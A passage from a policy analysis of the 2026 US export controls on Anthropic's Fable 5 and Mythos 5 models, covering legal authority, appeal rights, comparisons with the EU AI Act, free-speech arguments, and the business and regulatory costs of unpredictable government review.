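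Kessler, the head of BIS, has said that the letter needed no interagency review. He was comparing it with licence applications, which the State, Defense and Energy departments review, according to S&P Global. His statement does not settle whether anyone had identified frontier models as an emerging technology beforehand. If nobody had, Lutnick skipped the step this power depends on.

### Is remote use of a model an export?

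In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) separates three things the government might have wanted to control: the model's weights, some of its answers, and any use of the running model.

Export law applies most clearly to the model's weights, because an employee who can copy them has received the technology itself. Customers never receive the weights, so a control on the weights alone would have left Fable 5 available to the public. It would mainly have affected Anthropic's foreign staff, some of whom might have been needed to repair the safeguards.

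Use of the model counts as a deemed export only if it "releases" technology to the user. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that it probably does not. BIS explained in 2016 that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and that potential access to technology is not a release. A user who prompts Fable 5 sees its answer but not its weights or source code. Mayer Brown adds that BIS opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 treated remote use of cloud software as outside export controls, and that these opinions were still on the BIS website in June 2026. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access. This suggests that members thought existing law did not cover it, though legislators sometimes pass laws to confirm powers that officials already have.

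The government would probably reply that access might amount to a release if users can extract a model's abilities through distillation, which involves sending the model huge numbers of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. The Harvard essay compares distillation with reverse engineering. A skilled programmer can sometimes reconstruct source code from object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, yet the regulations expressly exclude object code from the deemed-export rule. Distillation also requires bulk use, so it is a better reason to limit suspicious accounts than to ban every foreign user.

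The government would have a stronger legal argument if it focused on the model's answers. If Fable 5 writes working attack code, the code might be technology for a controlled item, since US export rules have covered some intrusion software since 2022. The user receives the answer, so it has clearly been released. However, Lutnick's letter named the models and did not mention any type of answer. Rozenshtein points out that a concern about particular answers justifies a complete ban only if the developer's filters fail to stop them, and Anthropic and the government disagreed about whether the filters worked.

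Remote use was therefore probably not an export under the rules in force in June. Rozenshtein is more favorable to the government and calls its authority "plausible", but he also doubts that remote use counted as an export.

The Berman Amendment to the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, the basis of most US sanctions, sets a further limit. It stops the president from using that law to restrict "informational materials", such as books and films. Section 4817 bars the Commerce Secretary from using its power to control technology that the sanctions law exempts, although the Harvard essay treats the export regulations as lacking this limit. Lutnick may have brought the limit into the case by citing section 4817.

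Whether a model or its answers count as informational materials is an open question. In 2020 a federal judge in Washington blocked Trump's ban on new TikTok downloads partly because of the Berman Amendment. But TikTok carries its users' videos, so it is closer to a publisher than Fable 5 is.

### What a developer can do about a letter

If the developer of Heron, the imaginary Californian model, received a letter like Anthropic's, it could apply for a licence, as Lutnick told Anthropic to do. But BIS reviews applications under the military-intelligence rule with a "presumption of denial".

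It can also ask for reconsideration. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Appeals and Judicial Review*, anyone "directly and adversely affected" by an administrative action of BIS can appeal to the Under Secretary. The rule excludes some decisions, such as refusals to remove a company from the Entity List (GlobalSpec, *Appeals and Judicial Review*), but it does not mention is-informed letters. To grant an appeal in June, Under Secretary Kessler would have had to overrule his own bureau and his superior, Lutnick, who had signed the letter. The restriction stays in force during an appeal unless the Under Secretary suspends it.

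Export control decisions are harder to challenge in court than those of most federal agencies. Companies challenging an agency usually rely on the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, which lets a judge set aside an arbitrary decision. The 2018 export law (text on govinfo) exempts export controls from those provisions on court review. It also exempts them from the usual requirements to consult the public on a new rule and to give a licence holder written notice of the facts and a chance to comply before suspending its licence, which agencies can normally skip only in urgent cases.

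The developer can still argue that officials exceeded their powers or violated the Constitution. In *Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo* (2022), a Chinese textile company argued that the Commerce Department had no power to put it on the Entity List over alleged forced labour. The federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the listing because the company had not shown a clear violation of the law. A developer could lose for the same reason, even if its reading of "release" were better than the government's.

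A constitutional claim might at least get the government to disclose some of its evidence. In *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), the same court ruled that a Chinese-owned company had a right to see and respond to the unclassified evidence behind a presidential order to sell its wind farms. On that reasoning, Anthropic could have asked for the unclassified part of the government's case. But Ralls waited almost two years for its ruling, and BIS has its own procedure for protecting national security information in court.

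Anthropic negotiated instead of suing. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *License to Model* (2026) concludes that cooperation may bring faster and better results than a lawsuit, and it probably did in this case.

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued in federal court in Washington on 23 June to cancel the order, according to The Next Web (2026). The company claimed that the government had exceeded its powers under both the export law and the emergency-powers law, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later.

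When officials drop a restriction, they often argue that there is nothing left for a court to decide. They did so in *Defense Distributed et al v. United States Department of State et al* (2023), a Texas case about computer files for 3D-printed guns, after the State Department stopped regulating exports of the files. Legion would have a good counterargument, because Lutnick kept the power to reimpose the controls. In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), the government had taken a man off the No Fly List, but the Supreme Court let him continue his lawsuit because officials had not shown that they wouldn't put him back on it.

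On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in Congress asked Lutnick for some of the reasons that Anthropic said it never received. They sent him twelve questions in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), a letter published by Representative Sam Liccardo's office. They asked whether officials had shown Anthropic the evidence and let it repair the fault, whether other models had the same capability, and what the criteria were for lifting the restriction. On 26 June, the deadline they had requested for a reply, Lutnick let listed organisations use Mythos 5 again, citing "significant progress", according to Axios.

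### A provider's rights under the EU AI Act

A provider in the EU has more rights, and can use most of them before the Commission acts. Article 94 of the AI Act gives providers of general-purpose models the procedural rights in the EU's 2019 regulation on market surveillance. Officials must state the exact grounds for a measure and tell the company how to challenge it and by when. Before taking the measure, they must normally give the company at least ten working days to respond. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must also send the company its preliminary findings and hear the company's reply.

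| | US is-informed letter | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Hearing before the restriction | Not required | At least 10 working days, except in urgent cases |
| Reasons | Type of risk; in June, no evidence | Exact grounds |
| Reconsideration | By the head of BIS | Prompt review if officials acted without a hearing |
| Court review | Only for excess of power or constitutional claims | Annulment of the decision; for fines, power to change the amount |

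Under the exception for urgent cases, if the Commission considered a model an immediate danger, the provider could lose it as abruptly as Anthropic lost Fable 5 and would be heard only afterwards. The provider could ask the EU's General Court to suspend the measure, but a full judgment often takes years. A European provider's main advantage in an emergency is that it would learn which finding it had to disprove.

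### Code as speech

In the early 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in California, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written. The State Department classed it as a munition and told him he needed a licence. He sued with the help of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, and in May 1999 a federal appeals court ruled for him two to one in *Bernstein v. United States*.

The majority reasoned that cryptographers use source code to express ideas to each other. A licence requirement was therefore a prior restraint, meaning that speech needed government approval before publication. American courts accept prior restraints only with strong safeguards, such as limits on officials' discretion, short deadlines and quick access to a judge, which the encryption rules lacked. The court later withdrew the opinion so a larger panel could rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules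 before that panel ruled. *Bernstein* is therefore not a binding precedent, although another appeals court also held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects source code.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) made the argument again after the Anthropic order, writing that freedom of expression requires access to important software tools and that export controls are especially suspect when officials impose them without clear and fair standards.

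The argument is weaker for a hosted model than it was for Bernstein's program. He wanted to publish code that others could read, but Fable 5's users never see its code. Nobody can read a model's weights as an explanation of an idea. The *Bernstein* majority left open whether object code was protected, and weights are more like object code than source code.

Users could argue instead that they have a right to receive the model's answers, but courts have not settled whether they do. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida declined, at an early stage of the case, to treat a chatbot's output as speech. Foreign users abroad have no First Amendment rights. Officials could also argue that they were restricting what the models do, such as breaking into computers, rather than the ideas in their answers. An appeals court accepted a similar distinction in *Universal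 City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a case about software that unlocked copy-protected DVDs.

If a court found that restricting a model restricts speech, the June order's weakest point would be its lack of procedure, because Lutnick set no standard or deadline and provided no way to seek review by a judge. Developers that publish their weights and code have the best free-speech case, but the White House framework does not cover their models.

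### Does the voluntary review amount to licensing?

Executive Order 14409 disclaims mandatory licensing, but *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress, 2026) calls the review voluntary "in name only". The think tank, a frequent critic of the administration, bases this on how quickly the action against Anthropic and the delay of GPT-5.6 followed the order. Altman wrote that the limited preview had replaced "the open access launch we were planning on", so the request changed OpenAI's plans.

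This looks like licensing because OpenAI waited for approval and Kessler's remark about the "tools at our disposal" suggested a penalty for companies that do not wait. The disclaimer offers little protection, because it limits only what that section of the order authorises. Lutnick's export powers come from an Act of Congress, and he used them without relying on the order.

Other evidence does not fit so well. People close to Anthropic claim that officials tested and approved Fable 5 before its release. If so, the company lost its model after doing roughly what the order asks, and officials were not punishing it for avoiding a review. A real licence would have protected the company better. Only one case of export controls on a model is publicly known. It came before the framework existed, and no developer is known to have launched a model against the government's wishes since. The Congressional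 Research Service warned in July that the voluntary scheme could leave gaps if major developers declined to take part. Nobody outside the government knows what would happen to a developer that declined.

The think tank is right that large developers of closed models have strong reasons to treat a government request as an order. But it goes too far in calling the result a licensing system, because companies don't get the benefits of a licence, such as a decision with reasons and a right to sell the model afterwards.

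The Center for American Progress also accepts that the executive may need to restrict a dangerous model, and that the action against Anthropic's models may have been legitimate. Public consultation on a new rule takes months, while an attacker can use a jailbreak within minutes, and advance notice would encourage attackers to hurry. Two days before the letter, Amodei himself had argued that government should be able to block a model if outside assessment found unacceptable risks, though he also asked for protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, by a supporter of AI oversight, calls export control the administration's "fastest and least answerable instrument".

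BIS already has a fast power with more accountability. If a company is about to break the export rules, BIS can issue a temporary denial order without a hearing. It must explain why it gave no notice, publish the order and renew it to extend it beyond 180 days. The company can appeal to an administrative law judge, who has ten working days to recommend a decision. BIS could not simply have used this power against Anthropic, which was not about to break any rule. But officials evidently can act in an emergency and still give reasons and an end date.

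### The Pentagon dispute and the risk of favouritism

After Anthropic refused to lift its limits on military use of Claude, the Defense Department designated the company a "supply-chain risk". Just Security dates this to February 2026 and Fortune (2026) to March. EFF says the label effectively stopped federal agencies and contractors from doing business with Anthropic until a court suspended it with a preliminary injunction. EFF, which filed a brief supporting Anthropic, considers the designation clear retaliation for the company's public refusal.

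Some evidence links that dispute to the June order. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the export controls and wrote of Anthropic's removal from the Pentagon that "every passing day proves why that was the right move". Rozenshtein cites reports that the government had no plans to restrict other models with comparable cyber capabilities. According to Just Security, Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, called the order "baffling" because the same government was making it easier to sell advanced chips to China. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, criticised the lack of a reasoned and transparent process.

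But Hegseth did not run the department that issued the order, and his approval does not show that he influenced it. The warning about Fable 5 came from Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic with no obvious reason to help the Pentagon punish the company. Officials have described the controls as a last resort. They also asked OpenAI to restrict its next model, and they lifted the controls on Anthropic after 18 days, although they could have refused it licences for months.

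The last two facts are weaker evidence than they seem. OpenAI received a request, while Anthropic was threatened with criminal penalties. OpenAI's readiness to cooperate may explain the difference, but hostility towards Anthropic could also explain it. Officials would also have been likely to lift the measure quickly if they had wanted concessions from Anthropic, and they did obtain some.

Retaliation may therefore have been part of the motive, but the evidence does not support it as the main one. Officials could have answered much of the suspicion by testing several companies' models in the same way and publishing the scores. The secrecy around trusted partners creates a similar problem. The Center for American Progress imagines the White House giving the Republican Party early access to a new model before an election and refusing it to the Democrats. There is no evidence that anything like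 this has happened, but because the list of partners is unpublished, the public might not find out if it did.

A retaliation claim would have one legal advantage over EFF's argument about code, because it does not depend on whether a model is speech. Amodei's public criticism of the Pentagon's terms is plainly speech, and the government may not punish a company for it, even by using an otherwise lawful power. But Anthropic would have to prove that the government acted to punish it for that criticism. It would probably need officials' internal messages and their tests of competing models, which it could hope to get only by suing.

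## What unpredictability costs developers and users

A lawsuit against a restriction can take years, but a developer has to set launch dates long before a court rules. Most companies will therefore treat government intervention as a business risk and plan around it. The cost depends on how long a restriction lasts and how well the company can predict this.

### Waiting, and not knowing how long

In a hypothetical case, a developer has to announce a launch date before officials start their review. Each day it sets aside for the review costs 1 unit, because a finished model earns nothing before launch. Each day the launch slips past the announced date costs 3 units, because customers have made plans and the company has already booked staff and advertising.

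If every review takes exactly 30 days, the developer sets aside 30 days and pays 30 units.

Now suppose that 80% of reviews take no time at all and the other 20% take 150 days. The average is still 30 days, but the developer can't tell beforehand which kind of review it will get. If it sets aside b days, its average cost is:

b + 0.2 × 3 × (150 − b) = 90 + 0.4b

| Days set aside | Cost if the review takes no time | Cost if it takes 150 days | Average cost |
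|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 450 | 90 |
| 30 | 30 | 390 | 102 |
| 150 | 150 | 150 | 150 |

The cheapest plan is to set aside nothing, and even that costs three times as much on average as the fixed 30-day review.

If officials told the developer which kind of review to expect before it announced a date, it would set aside either 0 or 150 days and lose 30 units on average. Waiting therefore accounts for 30 of the 90 units, and the other 60 come from not knowing which review to expect. Early notice would save the developer those 60 units without shortening any review. A 60-day limit on every review would save slightly less, leaving an average loss of 36 units, and reviewers would have 90 fewer days for the hardest cases. The most helpful early notice here would be the NSA's decision on whether a model is covered, but Executive Order 14409 sets no deadline for that decision.

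The 3-to-1 penalty may be too high for AI developers. OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 two days after the government's reported green light, so a company can evidently release a hosted model quickly and may not need to commit to a date far ahead. If a late day cost no more than a planned one, the uncertain reviews would also cost 30. But the example also understates the cost of unpredictability, because it assumes the developer knows the odds and the longest possible wait, and Anthropic knew neither on 12 June.

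### Delays under published law in Europe

Companies also delay releases when the law is public. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, counted such delays in Europe in *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, which covers 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. The researchers compared access in the EU and the UK with access in the United States, then used public sources to judge the most likely reason for each gap.

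| | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|
| All releases delayed or withheld | 11% | 7% |
| Meta's releases delayed or withheld | About 26% | About 15% |
| Longest wait for the top-ranked model | 71 days, web version only | None |

The researchers tentatively attribute 56 of the 68 delays and non-releases mainly to regulation. Data protection law was the main obstacle, especially where companies had trained a model on personal data, and models for images, audio or live video faced more difficulty than text models. Nine cases had other main causes, such as a shortage of computing power or missing language support. The total probably counts a model twice if a company held it back from both markets, since 68 is close to 11% plus 7% of 375.

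The percentages don't measure how much users lost, because a short delay counts as much as a model that never arrived. The 71-day wait was for Claude 3 Opus, and European programmers could build software on that model as soon as Americans could. The reasons for the delays are also less certain than the dates, because a company that launches late has an incentive to blame a regulator instead of its own unfinished product. The study has not gone through formal peer review.

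The difference between the EU and the UK is better evidence about predictability, since both apply nearly the same data protection law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). If the law's wording alone had caused the delays, the two rates should have been closer. GovAI attributes the gap to more aggressive enforcement in the EU and slower clarification of how the law applies to language models. Meta made a similar complaint in 2024, when it decided to withhold models that handle images as well as text from the EU but not the UK. According to ITPro's *Meta won't release multimodal AI models in Europe*, the company suggested that GDPR was less of a problem than the time EU regulators took to interpret it.

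Uncertainty about how the rules apply therefore probably explains part of the delay. It is hard to say how much, because a company may also hold back a model when it knows exactly what a strict regulator wants but cannot comply. Delays became rarer over the period. GovAI thinks this may be due to clearer guidance from regulators, but also to the companies' growing commercial need to sell everywhere.

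Some of these delays may also have protected people. TechRepublic's *EU AI Rules Delay Tech Rollouts* reports that Meta's AI chatbots reached the EU 18 months after the United States. It also reports the opposing view of the consumer organisation BEUC and the privacy group noyb that developers have to make products that respect users' safety and privacy. If a company needs extra months to stop misusing personal data, its users benefit from the delay.

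GovAI found no strong evidence that the EU AI Act had delayed any release. This finding is only mildly reassuring, because the duties for general-purpose models applied for just ten months of the study period and the Commission could not enforce them until August 2026. John Lidiard, one of the researchers, said policymakers should consider delays to model access when they design AI rules (Markeviciute, 2026, *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says*).

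In the first five months of 2026, none of the four companies delayed or withheld a publicly released model in the EU or the UK. The US government's order then cut off Europeans' access to Fable 5. GovAI concluded that American national security concerns may now be a greater barrier to European access than regulation.

### When the FDA published guidelines for devices

Medical device approvals offer more direct evidence of what clearer instructions can do. The economist Ariel Dora Stern (2017) studied FDA approval times in *Innovation under regulatory uncertainty*. The first company to enter a new category of device waited 7.2 months (34%) longer than the second, which implies waits of roughly 28 and 21 months. Stern estimated that a delay of this length adds more than 7% to the total cost of bringing a new high-risk device to market.

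Stern found that approval times had little to do with a product's technological novelty, so the difficulty of assessing new technology does not seem to explain why pioneers waited longer. Companies waited much less once the FDA had published guidelines on what an application should contain and how reviewers would evaluate it. In the conference version of the study (Stern 2014), which used approvals from 1977 to 2007, the reduction for later entrants was about 40%. The 34% gap is safer to cite because it appears in both the conference version and the published article. Part of the 40% could also reflect the agency's growing experience with a type of device, which makes guidelines easier to write.

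Neither percentage applies to AI models. FDA approval is compulsory for these devices and takes years, while OpenAI's preview of GPT-5.6 lasted 13 days, 40% of which is about five days. But AI reviews do seem to be delayed for the same reason. Companies and officials lose time when they have to work out what evidence is needed while a review is under way, as Anthropic and the Commerce Department did in June 2026.

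AI guidelines would probably go out of date sooner than a guideline for heart valves, which can help every company that later builds a similar valve. Each new frontier model may have capabilities that no reviewer has seen, so instructions for documenting a jailbreak would stay useful longer than a list of dangerous tasks.

Faster approval does not justify less testing, however. *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, another study of medical devices, compared Europe with the United States, where testing requirements were stricter. Testing delayed new products and made them more expensive to launch, but it also helped buyers learn which ones worked. In the study's economic model, US policy was indistinguishable from the policy that produced the greatest total benefit, and the EU could have gained from more testing.

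### What customers lost in June 2026

When Anthropic withdrew Fable 5, it told developers that new sessions would use the customer's default model or Claude Opus 4.8, and that sessions already running on Fable 5 would end with an error. Software that called the model would get no response until its developers switched it to another one. The Estonian technology site am.ee reproduced the notice in *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida*.

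The damage was limited because the public had used Fable 5 for only three days. Subscribers could use it at no extra charge until 22 June, and all of Anthropic's other models stayed available. Few companies can have moved essential work to it before the suspension. Suspending a model that customers had relied on for a year would do much more harm.

Some accounts exaggerate the loss. Ashish Tandon, who runs the Indian security company Indusface, told Business Standard (*Fable 5 shutdown exposes geopolitics of AI access, risks of dependence*) that a technology used by hundreds of millions had been "revoked inside ninety minutes". Customers kept access for about nine hours after officials first called, and hundreds of millions of people are very unlikely to have adopted the model in three days. But he was right about the principle, because paying customers in India had followed the rules and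 still lost access without notice.

Switching to another model also takes work. Greenberg Traurig advised companies to find out which staff and offices had used the two models and whether an outside service was still sending requests to them. It also advised them to check their promises to customers, their data-handling rules, and any requirement to validate the new model before moving work to it. A bank that uses a model to review software may need to repeat its tests even if the replacement is just as good.

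Less is known about what companies did afterwards. One customer, Legion LegalTech, sued, but no public survey appears to show how many others signed up a second supplier or whether cloud platforms changed their contracts. Companies had a reason to do both. For a customer, a tested reserve model serves the same purpose as spare days in a launch schedule. It costs something every month but prevents a more expensive rush to switch later.

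A reserve model only helps if the government doesn't restrict it too. If officials want to vet every American model as capable as Mythos, a customer worried about intervention would need a weaker reserve model or a foreign one, which may bring its own security problems.

Customers may mind a delay before launch much less than a withdrawal. TechTarget's *Trump AI order targets frontier model prerelease review* suggests that many businesses would accept a modest wait in return for better security. This is a journalist's judgement, not a survey finding, but it is plausible because companies have usually built little on a model they have not yet received.

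### What allied governments concluded

Anthropic offered the European Union access to Mythos in early June, after weeks of negotiations. The EU lost that access days later, according to Chatham House. EU officials had no dispute with Washington over the model and could not have prevented the loss.

Britain's minister for AI and online safety, Kanishka Narayan, said the suspension had affected British as well as American customers and had raised the question of technological sovereignty, a country's ability to rely on technology it controls. am.ee reports that he also pointed to a £1.1 billion government investment in AI chips. His remarks show how a close ally interpreted the order, but do not establish that Britain spent more because of it.

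At the G7, there were attempts to renegotiate a "trusted partners" scheme for access to advanced models. Allies that take this route are trying to get onto the American list, but a place on it would not protect them if Washington could still change it without notice. Chatham House warned that a scheme for selected countries would make others more afraid of falling behind in cybersecurity.

Fortune (2026) predicted in June that foreign customers might gradually switch to models from their own countries, but added that Europe had no real competitor to the American ones. European buyers who want to leave therefore have few alternatives, so their continued use of American models is weak evidence that they trust American policy.

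The order also harmed safety. According to Chatham House, restricting foreign AI safety institutes' access weakens the evidence and cooperation that governments would need in a shared crisis. The order may have shut out Britain's AI Security Institute, which could have helped determine whether Fable 5 was dangerous.

### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic had to describe the main risks to its business in the prospectus for its stock-market listing, published on 26 October, and one of them was another government suspension. It described the June restrictions and warned that similar ones could follow, according to Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business*, a Reuters report based on an earlier look at the document. *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026) adds that a future restriction could last longer or extend to other models. Anthropic also disclosed that its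 export compliance had not always worked and that outsiders had got around its controls, so some of the risk comes from its own conduct.

Government contracts bring in less than 1% of Anthropic's annual revenue. The company is more worried about how others would react to a government action, and warned of "significant reputational harm" among customers, partners, employees and investors, whatever the outcome.

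Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon* that Anthropic warned that its dispute with the Pentagon, as distinct from the June order, could lead customers to delay or cancel purchases or to demand extra contractual protections. The dispute has been hard to predict. In August a district court largely sided with Anthropic and called the government's actions retaliatory, but in September a divided appeals panel upheld the Pentagon's designation of the company as a supply-chain risk. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case.

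A prospectus is better evidence that a risk exists than of its size. Companies list many risks, partly because investors can sue over any they omit. Anthropic's list fills about 94 of roughly 300 pages. Nvidia reported a precise figure for its H20 charge, but no comparable figure for Fable 5 appears to be public.

While the suspension was still in force, FutureSearch, a forecasting company, lowered its probability that Anthropic would complete the listing by 21 May 2027 from about 88% to about 78%. It expected the delay to come from regulators' questions about the new risk, not from lost customers. Semafor's *Anthropic’s conflict with Washington complicates its IPO* argued that it was hard to sell shares at a valuation of nearly $1 trillion while one of the company's key products was off the market.

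By October, Reuters was reporting a possible value of $2 trillion for Anthropic, and the company had gone ahead with its prospectus. The suspension therefore did not ruin the listing. But the higher figure does not show that the risk had no effect on the valuation, since Anthropic's business may have grown enough to offset a substantial discount.

### Do secret rules favour large developers?

A coalition of more than 25 members, led by Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology, asked the White House to publish its review framework, arguing that secrecy strengthens the biggest laboratories. Stan reports that smaller developers, such as open-source ones, had generally missed the preview.

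Some companies received a briefing and others did not, but it is less clear how much the briefed companies gained. Semafor reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details before the meeting on 4 August, whereas Axios reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. Both reports could be true if the final text differed from the draft, but it is still uncertain whether the large companies helped to shape the rules or just heard about them first.

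At present the harm to most small developers is probably modest, because few of them can afford to train the kind of model the framework covers. Developers just below the frontier have the most to lose. Such a company might have to decide whether to submit its first very capable model without knowing what the review involves, while its larger competitors do know. Semafor called this a complicated choice for companies that had not been briefed.

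Lisa Falzone of Athena Security told TechTarget that a federal review could become a "meaningful trust signal" when businesses choose an AI supplier. A company that doesn't know how to enter the review could then lose sales to one that has completed it, even if its own model is safer. No purchasing data yet supports this prediction.

Large developers can also better afford to wait, an advantage that publishing standards would not remove. A start-up with enough cash for a year uses up a twelfth of it during a 30-day review. Evidence from medical devices is consistent with this. In the 2014 version of her paper, Stern found that the share of financially constrained companies was 25% to 52% lower among pioneers than among followers. In *Regulating the Innovators*, Rogers found that when the FDA relaxed its requirements for some devices, innovation increased most among smaller and less experienced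 companies, and severe injuries did not increase.

Both studies concern the burden of regulation in general, so they cannot show how much worse secret rules are than public ones for small companies. A long public rulebook can also favour companies with large legal departments. Still, publishing the framework would remove the advantage of knowing the rules privately, with little downside as long as officials kept the test questions classified.

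Anthropic and OpenAI were both in contact with officials before a launch, and the government still intervened. Large companies may have better access to the officials who decide, but so far the only developers known to have had a release restricted are large companies.

### Will developers slow down or withhold models?

Neil Chilson and Adam Thierer, who work for think tanks that favour light regulation, predicted in June that unexplained export controls would make companies "slow-walk new models". R Street Institute's *Anthropic model takedown fuels warning of ‘ad hoc’ AI regulation* quotes their argument. Fortune also suggested that OpenAI might hesitate over its next release for fear that a similar order would cost it billions in revenue.

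In the example at the start of this section, an extra day of buffer costs 1 unit and saves 3 if the developer needs it, so such caution makes sense only if the chance of needing it is above one in three. A developer facing a 20% chance of a long review should add no buffer. If instead 40% of reviews took 75 days and the rest took no time, the average would still be 30 days, but the developer would do best to set aside 75 days for every launch, at a cost of 75 units. Frequent interventions can therefore slow every release, even if each intervention is shorter.

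A schedule buffer also protects only against delays before launch. Anthropic could have released Fable 5 a month later and still received a letter three days after the release. The extra month would have reduced that risk only if officials had used it to test the model and raise objections. Developers that fear a suspension may benefit more from better contact with the government than from a slower schedule, which may be one reason Anthropic promised better contact in the June settlement.

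Events in the following months do not support a strong version of the prediction. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all released new frontier models between July and November. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra and Anthropic delayed training its next model, but both cited safety reasons. The known delays that companies attributed to the government were short and came from a direct request or planned government tests, so they do not show that developers held back out of fear.

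This record cannot rule out a smaller effect. Without the June interventions, competition might have led companies to release the same models even sooner, and companies do not publish when a model was ready. A company that postponed a launch to avoid trouble with Washington would have little reason to say so. Staged releases became common in the autumn, but Anthropic had already voluntarily restricted Mythos Preview in April, so the government cannot have been the only cause.

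Research on medical devices had a similar gap for years. *The European Medical Device Ecosystem*, a 2026 review, notes that until recently the claim that delays under the EU's device law reduced innovation rested largely on companies' own reports. To get better evidence for AI, researchers would need to know when each developer finished a model, gave officials access to it, and launched it. The government already has some of these dates for the models it has reviewed, and could publish them after launch without revealing anything about its tests.

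## When to fix rules in advance, and proposals that combine both

Developers can plan around published criteria, but someone has to write them first, and they may go out of date before they have been useful enough to justify that work. In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), the legal economist Louis Kaplow analysed when it is worth writing rules in advance.

### Rules, standards and the number of cases

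Kaplow used "standard" to mean almost the opposite of a published standard. By his definition, lawmakers fix the content of a rule before people act, as with a speed limit of 55 miles an hour, but leave the content of a standard to whoever judges the case afterwards, as with a ban on driving at an excessive speed. The pass marks in China's filing test are therefore rules. The European Commission's power to act on grounds of "urgency" is published, but it is closer to a standard because nobody will know what "urgency" covers until the Commission has used the power.

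A rule takes more work at the start because officials have to study the problem and decide where to draw the line. With a standard, they skip that work, but officials, developers and lawyers must then answer the same question again in every case. A rule is worth writing when the work it saves across all the cases exceeds the extra work of writing it.

In a hypothetical example, it costs 200 units to write criteria for releasing frontier models. Each review costs 5 units with the criteria and 15 without them. The criteria save 10 units per review, so they recover their cost after 20 reviews, which takes two years at ten reviews a year. If new models make the criteria obsolete after one year, the government recovers only 100 of the 200 units it spent.

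Ten cases a year is plausible. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a line-by-line critique of OpenAI's policy proposals, counts roughly five frontier laboratories, so each would need to submit two models a year. Writing the rules may take more work than it seems. Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in 2022, and Khan notes that four years later there was still no settled definition of the incidents companies must report.

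The example has so far ignored wrong decisions, such as withdrawing a harmless model or leaving a dangerous one on sale. Suppose each wrong decision costs 100 units:

| | Cost of review | Chance of a wrong decision | Average total per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| No criteria | 15 | 20% | 35 |
| New criteria | 5 | 10% | 15 |
| Outdated criteria | 5 | 30% | 35 |

New criteria now save 20 units a case and repay their cost within a year. If officials leave them unchanged, the criteria save nothing in the second year. If officials can update them for 50 units a year, the government gains 150 units in every later year. So the cost of updating the criteria can matter more than the cost of first drafting them.

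The example also treats all mistakes as equally bad. If one mistake could kill many people, a small difference in how often the methods make such mistakes would outweigh every other number in the table.

### The case for discretion

Officials can act against one model within hours, whereas a new rule takes months. This is a good reason to have an emergency power, but it doesn't justify leaving the conditions for using that power unwritten, because a legislature can set them in advance and officials can then apply them within hours. The need for speed does justify acting on weaker evidence on the first day, provided that officials have to produce better evidence soon afterwards.

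A more serious argument is that nobody can list in advance everything a new model might do. A benchmark for hacking would not measure a model's skill at recruiting human accomplices. Mythos is a weak example of this problem, because Biden's 2023 executive order named the automated discovery and exploitation of software flaws as a danger about two and a half years before Anthropic announced the model. The government still lacked a way to measure the danger and a procedure for handling it. For dangers nobody has foreseen, a law can define the harm that justifies intervention, such as a certain number of deaths, without specifying how a model would cause it.

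Fixed limits also encourage evasion. Nvidia designed its H20 chip to stay just under the published export limits, and officials stopped its sale to China simply by sending a letter. But evasion works best when the limit applies to a proxy for danger, such as processing speed or training compute. If the limit applies to a dangerous capability itself, a developer can avoid triggering it only by building a less dangerous model, which is the purpose of the rule, or by hiding what the model can do, which a law can punish.

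### The case for published criteria

The first benefit of fixing rules in advance is that companies and their customers can plan, which may save more than a shorter review would. However, a government can abandon a published rule, as the Trump administration did with the AI Diffusion Rule two days before companies had to comply. Publishing a rule helps companies plan much more if the rule is hard to withdraw.

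Published criteria also make unequal treatment visible. If two companies' models get the same score and officials restrict only one, the officials have to explain the difference. The criteria themselves can still favour someone. Khan argues that whoever defines a benchmark determines what counts as dangerous, so a neutral law can amount to an industry-run regime if the companies write the tests. Critics can at least find that kind of bias in a public document, which they can't do when the decision is private.

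The third benefit is that officials and companies can learn from earlier decisions. Kaplow pointed out that a decision under a standard can become a rule for later cases if it sets a precedent. In the invented example, the first review without criteria costs 15 units, but similar reviews later might cost only 5. Lutnick's settlement with Anthropic could have set such a precedent if he had published the test he applied. A hasty first decision could become a bad rule, but officials can reduce that risk by publishing their reasons and stating that the precedent is provisional.

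These arguments suggest using both approaches. Model releases recur and raise similar questions, so writing criteria for them in advance is likely to be worth the effort. Officials need more room for judgement in emergencies, within limits set beforehand, because emergencies are rare and differ from one another. Most of the 2026 proposals combine the two in roughly this way.

### Anthropic's plan

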